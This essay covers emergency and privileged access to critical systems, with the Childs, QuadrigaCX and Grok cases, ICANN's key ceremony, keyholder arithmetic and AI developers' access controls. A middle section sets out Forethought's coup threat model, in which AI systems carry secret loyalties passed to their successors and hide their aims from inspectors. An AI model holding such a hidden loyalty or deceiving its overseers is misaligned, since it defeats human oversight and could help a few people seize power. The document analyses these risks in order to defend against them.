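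On 9 July 2008, managers told Childs that they were reassigning him and asked for the passwords. He said he no longer had access, then gave them passwords that did not work. Police arrested him on 12 July, and he gave the correct passwords to Mayor Gavin Newsom on 21 July. The network ran without an outage for those 12 days, but the city could not diagnose faults, change configurations or add departments. It also postponed maintenance that required switching off the power, because it might have lost the configurations.

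The harm in this case came from Childs's refusal to hand over the passwords. The city paid consultants $646,000 to evaluate the network and spent staff time worth another $220,000 on regaining access. A jury convicted Childs of disrupting or denying computer services to an authorised user. The judge sentenced him to four years in prison, and a later order required him to pay nearly $1.5 million in restitution. Childs testified that he had been protecting the network from managers who were too lax about security. The prosecution answered that he had not mentioned security when he refused.

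### QuadrigaCX and the missing money

Gerald Cotten, chief executive of the Canadian cryptocurrency exchange QuadrigaCX, died in India in December 2018, and the exchange stopped operating within two months. It owed about C$215 million to more than 76,000 clients, and the bankruptcy trustee could recover or identify only C$46 million. According to CTV News, most people at first thought investors had lost millions because only Cotten had the password to the exchange's encrypted wallets.

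The Ontario Securities Commission's *OSC publishes investigative report of QuadrigaCX* (2020) attributes the collapse to fraud and reports that most of the money was gone before Cotten died. He opened accounts under false names, credited them with money and crypto assets that did not exist, and traded with real clients. When he lost, he used other clients' deposits to cover withdrawals. This trading caused about C$115 million of the C$169 million in losses. He lost another C$28 million by trading clients' assets on other platforms without their permission.

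Most of the harm therefore came from misuse, although it was first reported as loss. A spare copy of the password would have recovered little, because Quadriga had almost no assets in its final months. A second person with access might have noticed the shortage earlier, but according to Banking Dive, Cotten had been in sole control since 2016, with no proper oversight or bookkeeping.

Cotten's control over the platform's records made the fraud possible, because he could show clients balances that looked real. Investigators had to reconstruct the platform's affairs partly from the records of banks and payment companies, which he did not control. Their findings are the views of the commission's staff, and no court or tribunal has tested them. They still suggest that when a sole keyholder disappears, an organisation should look for the keys and also check what they were protecting.

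### The changes to Grok's instructions

Grok is a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, and its standing instructions affect its answers to users everywhere. In February 2025, users noticed that these included an instruction to ignore sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Nolan (2025) reported in *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results* that Igor Babuschkin, an xAI co-founder, said an employee had made the change without asking anyone, believing it would help. Babuschkin also said that Musk was not involved and that xAI reversed the change as soon as people pointed it out.

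Another change followed at 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May. Grok began raising claims of "white genocide" in South Africa when asked about baseball, video games and a streaming service, Newsday (2025) reported. Nearly two days later, xAI said an employee had made the change without authorisation. Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025) quotes the company's admission that someone had circumvented its review process. xAI did not name the employee, according to WSVN. It promised stricter review, round-the-clock monitoring and publication of Grok's instructions.

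Both incidents were misuse of access, even if the employee in February meant well. Neither began with an emergency, and Childs and Cotten did not gain sole control through one either. These cases therefore show what people can do with privileged access, but not how often they abuse it during an emergency.

Users discovered the February change because they could read Grok's instructions, and the May change because its replies were so strange. Jen Golbeck, a computer scientist who tested Grok, thought someone had written in a particular response and mistakenly made it appear much too often. A more careful change could have lasted longer. Grok also questioned the Holocaust death toll, and The Decoder (2025) reported that xAI had not said whether this was connected to the change of 14 May, so even after xAI had found the change, outsiders could not tell which answers it had affected.

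These accounts rely on xAI's own statements. Its new review process might stop an employee acting alone, but it would not protect users from a change the company's leaders wanted. The investor Paul Graham wrote at the time that it would be bad if widely used AI systems "got editorialized on the fly by those who controlled them."

### From privileged access to coups

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar extend this concern in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), arguing that advanced AI could allow a small group, or even one person, to seize control of a country. Today, leaders need soldiers, officials and other workers to cooperate, and those people can refuse. Davidson adds in an AXRP interview, *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, that leaders who want more power usually have to offer a justification their supporters can accept. If AI systems could do the supporters' work,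 leaders would no longer have to persuade them.

The report identifies three risk factors. The first is singular loyalty, in which an AI workforce openly obeys one leader. This could happen without anyone plotting it. For example, an army might buy robots trained to follow both the law and the head of state, without settling which comes first if they conflict.

An AI system with a secret loyalty would appear to serve an institution while working for somebody else. The head of an AI company could order obedient AI systems to build this loyalty into their successors, which would pass it on to later generations. Some of those later systems might control military equipment. This would be an extreme version of the seed-data problem, because engineers would use compromised systems to build, and perhaps test, the new ones.

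With exclusive access, a few people would keep the most capable AI systems for themselves and use them for hacking, weapons design or political strategy. An executive might demand unrestricted use to work faster, and a government might restrict everyone else's use for security reasons. Exclusive access could also help someone give an AI system a secret loyalty that outsiders with weaker tools would miss.

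Forethought expects crises to increase the danger, because a war or natural disaster could lead governments to deploy AI quickly and with little scrutiny. An organisation rushing a repair after an outage faces the same pressure on a much smaller scale.

The documented cases support only the early steps of this argument. One employee could change how Grok answered people everywhere, Childs could withhold passwords from his managers, and Cotten could hide what he was doing for years. But none of them used AI systems with hidden loyalties or tried to take over a government. Childs had to give up the passwords within two weeks, and xAI reversed both changes to Grok.

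The coup scenarios also assume much more capable AI. Forethought says all three risk factors depend on systems far beyond those of April 2025, when it would have been very difficult to put a secret loyalty into a prominent system without anyone noticing. Researchers had already trained models to hide their aims until they could act on them, but Forethought describes the deception possible at that time as basic and easy to discover.

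One objection is that armies inspect what they buy and that established democracies have rarely had military coups. Davidson accepts the historical point, but thinks it depends largely on soldiers who would refuse illegal orders. On inspections, Forethought replies that the company building a system might have much better AI than the inspectors. A plotter might also need only a minority of the armed forces, provided the rest did nothing. The disagreement is about whether AI could replace the people whose refusal now prevents a coup, and whether inspectors could find a hidden loyalty in a system more capable than their own tools.

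### The case for concentrated authority

Organisations have good reasons to give privileged access to very few people. A single engineer with full authority can act at once, whereas NATS's design experts had to work through colleagues. Responsibility is also clearer when only one person can make a change, because if ten people share a password, each can say that somebody else used it.

Fewer accounts also give thieves fewer targets. If each account has a 1% chance of being stolen in a year, independently of the others, the chance that at least one is stolen is about 18% with 20 accounts and 3% with three. The Childs case gives some support to this worry. CIO's *Sorting out the facts in the Terry Childs case* reports that after his arrest, the district attorney's office put passwords for the city's remote-access service in public court records. Nearly two days later, the city changed them,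 which locked everyone out until they updated their settings. The published passwords would not have been enough to break in, because they were only one part of a two-part login.

The need for speed best justifies letting one person stop a system immediately, which does not require privileged access or the power to rewrite it. Once the service has stopped safely or staff are running it by hand, spending another half hour examining a repair usually does little harm. Speed is a stronger reason for granting privileged access when a system cannot stop safely and nobody can run it without its software.

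Putting one person in charge makes accountability easier only if others can see what that person does and are willing to act. Tong knew who controlled San Francisco's network but avoided confronting him. Cotten had sole control of Quadriga, and his clients could not see how he used it.

The risk of theft is a reason to limit emergency access, but it does not justify having only one keyholder. Suppose each keyholder independently has a 5% chance of being unreachable in an emergency and a 1% chance each year of having their key stolen. With one keyholder, the organisation is locked out in one emergency out of 20. With three, this falls to one in 8,000, while the yearly risk of theft rises to about 3%. Going from three keyholders to 20 would raise the risk of theft about sixfold and barely reduce the risk of a lockout further.

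## Dividing and checking emergency access

Having several keyholders protects an organisation against a lockout, but any of them could misuse the access. The organisation can reduce this risk by requiring keyholders to act together and having someone else check what they did. The benefits office whose AI system had the wrong income limit shows how this could work.

### The procedure

The office should first separate the people who keep the service running from those who may alter the system. During the failure, only the clerks decide claims, working by hand, and only the engineers can change the income limit. The clerks' decisions then help to check the repair, because someone has to explain any case where the corrected system produces a different result. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) calls this division of roles "separation of duties" in its catalogue of security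 controls. It also advises that people who administer access should not administer the audit records. Someone who did both could give themselves access and delete the record of it.

At least two people should then approve the change before it takes effect. NIST calls this dual authorisation. The approvers need to see the exact change and a list of past claims that it would decide differently. NIST suggests rotating the duty so that the same two people do not always approve each other's work. An earlier version of the control, reproduced in Tenable's *AC 3(2)*, did not require dual authorisation when an immediate response was needed to protect public safety. In the current version, NIST only tells organisations to consider the risk of delay. The benefits office does not need an exception, since its clerks can work by hand while a second engineer reads the change.

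Emergency access should start only after someone declares a failure, and it should end on its own. NIST recommends disabling emergency accounts automatically after a set period rather than at the administrator's convenience. The office might allow four hours and require fresh approval for an extension. The engineer's changes remain after the account closes, so temporary changes also need an expiry date. Terry Childs's modems stayed in place long after the fire that had justified them. A few accounts of last resort, for use when the normal login system is down, have to remain available permanently, so they need closer monitoring.

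The system should record every action in a place the engineer cannot alter, such as a separate computer that another team runs. Tenable's *Dual Authorization* reproduces a NIST control under which two people must approve the deletion of audit records. When someone corrects a wrong income limit, the old and new values are enough to show what happened. The organisation has to keep more when someone replaces a model's weights, including the old weights and the code and data that produced the new ones, because reviewers can learn very little from a log entry that only records the replacement.

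Someone outside the chain of command should review the work within a few days. The reviewer should not report to anyone who declared the emergency, made the change or approved it, and should have the authority to get the change reversed. The reviewer's main task is to compare the change with the fault it was meant to fix. If the engineer was supposed to correct an income limit but also edited the rule on savings, the reviewer should ask why. NIST allows a faster route, an "audited override" of the normal controls, for threats to life or to an organisation's critical work. The organisation defines in advance who may use the override and when, and reviews the records afterwards.

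If engineers have to rebuild the system, they should use copies of the seed data that they could not have changed. Another department or an outside firm can hold these copies. For model weights, Forethought recommends taking a digital fingerprint immediately after training and storing it in several safe places. The fingerprint is a short code calculated from the weights, and changing even one weight produces a different code. It can show that nobody has altered the weights since training, but not that the training data were sound.

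NIST's controls leave many details blank for each organisation to fill in, including which commands need two approvals and how long emergency accounts last. An organisation could truthfully say it follows the controls and still let emergency accounts run for a year. A buyer or regulator should ask for the values the organisation chose.

### ICANN's root key ceremony

The best-documented use of divided access is to protect the internet's domain name system, which turns names such as example.org into numerical addresses. A cryptographic key at the top of the system, the root key signing key, lets computers check that the answers they receive are genuine. ICANN, the non-profit organisation that coordinates the system, normally uses this key four times a year in a formal ceremony.

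The key is stored in tamper-resistant devices that never connect to a network and can destroy the key if someone interferes with them, according to APNIC's *Signing the root in public* (2025). Under IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025), a device works only when three of seven "crypto officers" take part. The officers must come from separate organisations unaffiliated with ICANN, PTI (the ICANN affiliate that runs the ceremony) or Verisign, which maintains the root zone. The policy publishes the PIN for the officers' cards, 11223344, so security does not depend on a secret password.

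It depends instead on physical keys and witnesses. Each officer has a safe deposit box that opens only with two keys, the officer's and the ceremony administrator's (IANA, *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Procedure*, 2024). The administrator may not enter the ceremony room without a witness.

ICANN keeps encrypted backups at each site. Seven people outside ICANN each hold a share of the key that unlocks the backups, and recovery requires five shares. Once a year, every holder must prove they still have their share. San Francisco never made a comparable check of the passwords in Childs's sealed envelope.

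The ceremony is a good model for independence but not for speed. ICANN only has to be able to hold one at 30 days' notice, and it can wait that long because each ceremony normally produces signatures for the next three months. In February 2020, a fault cut off access to a safe the day before a ceremony. Davies (2020), in *Rescheduling Root KSK Ceremony 40*, told participants that ICANN had postponed the event without interrupting the service and had a complete replica facility in Virginia as a backup. An organisation that wants outside keyholders for an AI system also needs a way to keep waiting safe, such as a safe stop or staff who can do the work by hand.

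The pandemic then prevented many officers from travelling to the April ceremony. Without new signatures, computers that checked them would have started to reject genuine answers in July. ICANN's *Contingency Plans for Key Signing Key Ceremony* (2020) set out four options: a normal ceremony, one with only US-based participants, one with local staff, and no signing. They also specified who could decide to move from each option to the next. PTI's president could give up the normal ceremony, but only ICANN's board could suspend signing.

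ICANN held the ceremony with local staff. According to Digital Watch's *ICANN announced modified DNS root zone key-signing key ceremony* (2020), four outside representatives sent in their deposit-box keys, and different staff members looked after them. Several people still had to act together, but they now worked for ICANN or its affiliate. ICANN tried to compensate with an outside auditor, a live stream and remote participation by the representatives. These measures would have helped outsiders notice misuse, but not necessarily prevent it. ICANN's *Conducting a Key Signing Ceremony in the Face of COVID-19* explains that ICANN also produced nine months of signatures at once so that it would not need another ceremony that year.

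### Five keyholders

Suppose an organisation has five keyholders. Each has a 90% chance of being reachable in time and a 2% chance of being corrupt or having their key stolen, independently of the others.

| Approvals needed | Access available | Open to abuse |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.999% | 9.6% |
| 2 | 99.95% | 0.38% |
| 3 | 99.1% | 0.008% |

If any one keyholder is enough, a lockout happens only when all five are unreachable, which has a probability of 0.1⁵, or one in 100,000. Abuse is possible if at least one is corrupt, which has a probability of 1 − 0.98⁵, or 9.6%. If two must approve, abuse requires at least two corrupt keyholders. The probability that exactly one is corrupt is 5 × 0.02 × 0.98⁴, or 9.2%, and subtracting this leaves a 0.38% probability that abuse is possible.

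Requiring two approvals instead of one raises the risk of a lockout by 0.045 percentage points and cuts the risk of abuse by 9.2 points. One approval would be better only if a lockout did over 200 times as much harm as an abuse. Adding a third approval raises the lockout risk by another 0.81 points and cuts the abuse risk by only 0.38, so it is justified only if an abuse is more than twice as harmful as a lockout. These comparisons assume one emergency in the period that the 2% covers. With ten emergencies, an abuse would have to be more than 20 times as harmful to justify the third approval.

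An organisation can also make lockouts less likely by adding keyholders. Under the same assumptions, a lockout would occur in about one emergency in 5,700 if any three of seven people can approve access, as in ICANN's ceremony, compared with one in 117 for any three of five. The risk of abuse rises, but only from 0.008% to 0.026%.

A corrupt keyholder may also refuse to help, as Childs did. If every corrupt keyholder refuses, the availability of access requiring three of five approvals falls from 99.1% to 98.6%.

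### What breaks the sums

These figures assume that the keyholders are independent. If there is a 1% chance that a single event compromises all five, the risk of abuse with three required approvals rises from 0.008% to about 1%, roughly 130 times as high. Requiring all five approvals would still leave the risk at about 1%, because the same event compromises every keyholder.

If a superior can order all five keyholders to approve a change, the records would show three signatures even though only one person made the decision. Keyholders need a right to refuse without risking their jobs, and at least one should work for a different employer. Even without an order, colleagues at the same company may share a financial interest in restoring the service quickly or hiding the fault.

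Shared equipment has the same effect. If all five approve changes through one phone app, a thief who breaks into the app's server may not need to deceive any of them. An app outage can also cause a lockout. If the app is down in 1% of emergencies, access is available in at most 99% of them, however many keyholders there are. This is another common-cause failure, so a backup approval method helps only if it uses different equipment.

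Outside keyholders may know too little about the system to judge a repair. An organisation could require one approval from an engineer who understands the change and another from an outsider who checks that the failure is real and that the engineer is following the procedure. It should count these approvals as two different checks, because the outsider may not notice a harmful line of code.

### Anyone may stop it, nobody may change it alone

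Because stopping a system is different from changing it, a simple rule is to let anyone on duty stop it but require at least two people to change it. This allows a fast response to danger without giving one person lasting control. The rule would have let a single manager at Waymo pause the service during the San Francisco power cut, and would have prohibited one employee from rewriting Grok's instructions alone at night.

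The rule needs a precise definition of stopping. At Three Mile Island, operators stopped the emergency pumps, which removed the reactor's protection. Switching off a safety check, a monitor or a log should therefore count as a change and need a second person. Going back to an earlier version of the software is harder to classify. An organisation could let one person restore the last version that two people had approved, but not any older version, since some may have known weaknesses.

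The main objection is that a person with the power to stop an essential service, such as benefit payments or a hospital's prescribing system, can hurt people or demand something in return for restarting it. An honest operator may also stop it by mistake. If 200 employees can stop the service, and each has a 0.1% chance a year of doing so wrongly, the chance of at least one wrongful stop in a year is about 18%. Limiting the power to ten people on duty reduces this to about 1%.

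One reply is that others can see and reverse a stop, which is often not true of a harmful change. But they can reverse it only if the person who stopped the system cannot prevent the restart. The organisation should therefore let two other people check the system and then restart it without that person's consent.

The reply fails where a short interruption does permanent harm. Restarting a ventilator after ten minutes, for example, will not revive the patient. A stop can also be part of an attack, for instance by forcing the organisation to rely on staff who have lost their skills or on a less secure spare system. ICANN gave its board the final decision on suspending signatures because widespread outages were likely. The rule works best for systems that can stop safely. For other systems, one person could be allowed to limit the system to giving advice or to move a small part of the service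 to manual work, while a full shutdown would need two people.

### How the controls fail in use

People often share passwords for convenience, especially when the person with access is asleep or on holiday. NIST warns that shared accounts reduce accountability. Signs of sharing include an account that is used while its owner is on leave or from two cities at once, and a pair of approvals that come from the same computer within seconds. Managers should also check that the rota includes someone with access at night, because punishing staff will not solve the problem if it doesn't.

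Approvers may also stop reading what they approve. If someone accepts a 400-line change in 20 seconds, they cannot have checked it. A very high approval rate is a weaker sign of this, because good engineers may submit few bad changes. The organisation can test approvers by sending them deliberately harmful changes to a copy of the system. Approvers who cannot understand the changes need to be trained or replaced, while those who can may have too many requests to review.

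Staff may declare emergencies too readily if the emergency route is much quicker than the normal one. If ordinary approval takes two days and emergency approval takes ten minutes, an engineer with a deadline has a strong reason to call a minor fault an emergency. The signs of overuse are a growing share of changes made with emergency access, and declarations without a matching fault report or complaint. Refusing more declarations could make people hesitate in a real emergency. Speeding up ordinary approvals is safer because it gives honest staff less reason to avoid them.

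A careful attacker can avoid leaving these signs. Two conspirators can wait a plausible time between approvals and write a convincing fault report. The outside reviewer therefore also has to examine a random sample of changes that look normal.

### What AI developers have promised

Forethought's report on AI-enabled coups recommends several of these controls for companies that build advanced AI. One team would write the description of how a model should behave, another would turn it into training data, and a third would train the model. Several people would review all the code used in development. Companies would restrict access to model versions that lack safeguards, for example by requiring permission from several people and logging every use.

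Forethought considers senior executives the most serious threat, because they may already have the permissions they need or be able to demand them. It therefore wants security that even they cannot bypass. It also recommends outside audits for secret loyalties, in which auditors can see the training data and the model's internals. It cites research by Marks and colleagues in which teams with access to the training data found a hidden objective in a model, while a team that could only query the model did not.

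All of this would slow development. Researchers routinely retrain models slightly, and any such retraining could remove a safeguard. Forethought says more research is needed on how to prevent this. It also accepts that two people could conspire to write and approve harmful code, and that a powerful leader could remove many of the protections.

*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar case for AI systems that companies use internally, whether or not they later release them. It recommends access levels based on need, a team to supervise internal use and a separate oversight board.

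Developers have adopted some of these ideas. OpenAI said in 2024 that access to research systems containing model weights required approval from more than one person, and that many permissions expired unless renewed. Anthropic said in May 2025 that two people had to authorise access to its weights. Both companies presented these measures mainly as protection against theft. Anthropic's policy at the time did not require its defences to withstand sophisticated insiders, the group that worries Forethought most.

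xAI published Grok's standing instructions after the unauthorised change of May 2025, as it had promised. In July, Grok praised Hitler in posts on X. xAI blamed an update to the software around the model, which had been live for 16 hours. The promised review and monitoring had not kept the update from reaching users. The same month, users found that a new version of Grok sometimes searched for Musk's opinions before answering controversial questions, although its instructions did not tell it to. Reading the instructions can expose a crude change, but they are only one part of the core logic.

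The broadest promise is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump signed in September 2026 with the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes its four layers: internal controls, an internal team to check them, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee that receives the reports. The accord is voluntary, and Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it does not establish a common, government-appointed auditor or a single testing method.

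The accord could give AI companies the outside reviewer that the emergency procedure needs, but it does not specifically address privileged access. Its first layer covers how companies stop their models from hacking or accessing systems in unintended ways, and does not mention employees who alter the models. The auditor reports to the company's own board committee, and none of the four layers requires publication. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who will audit the auditors. She runs a firm that sells AI assessments, so she has a commercial interest in the answer, but the question is fair when no common standard exists.

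Independent checking is much more developed for ICANN's key than for AI models. According to IANA's *KSK Document Management Procedure v3.7*, an outside auditor checks each year whether the key's operators follow their documented procedures. The public can also inspect scripts, logs and photographs of the ceremonies. When OpenAI and Anthropic announced their controls on model weights, they did not report an outside test of whether one person could still make a change alone. The accord's auditors could run that test on a copy of a live system by asking an engineer to change the model without a second approval, and then asking a senior executive to order the same change.
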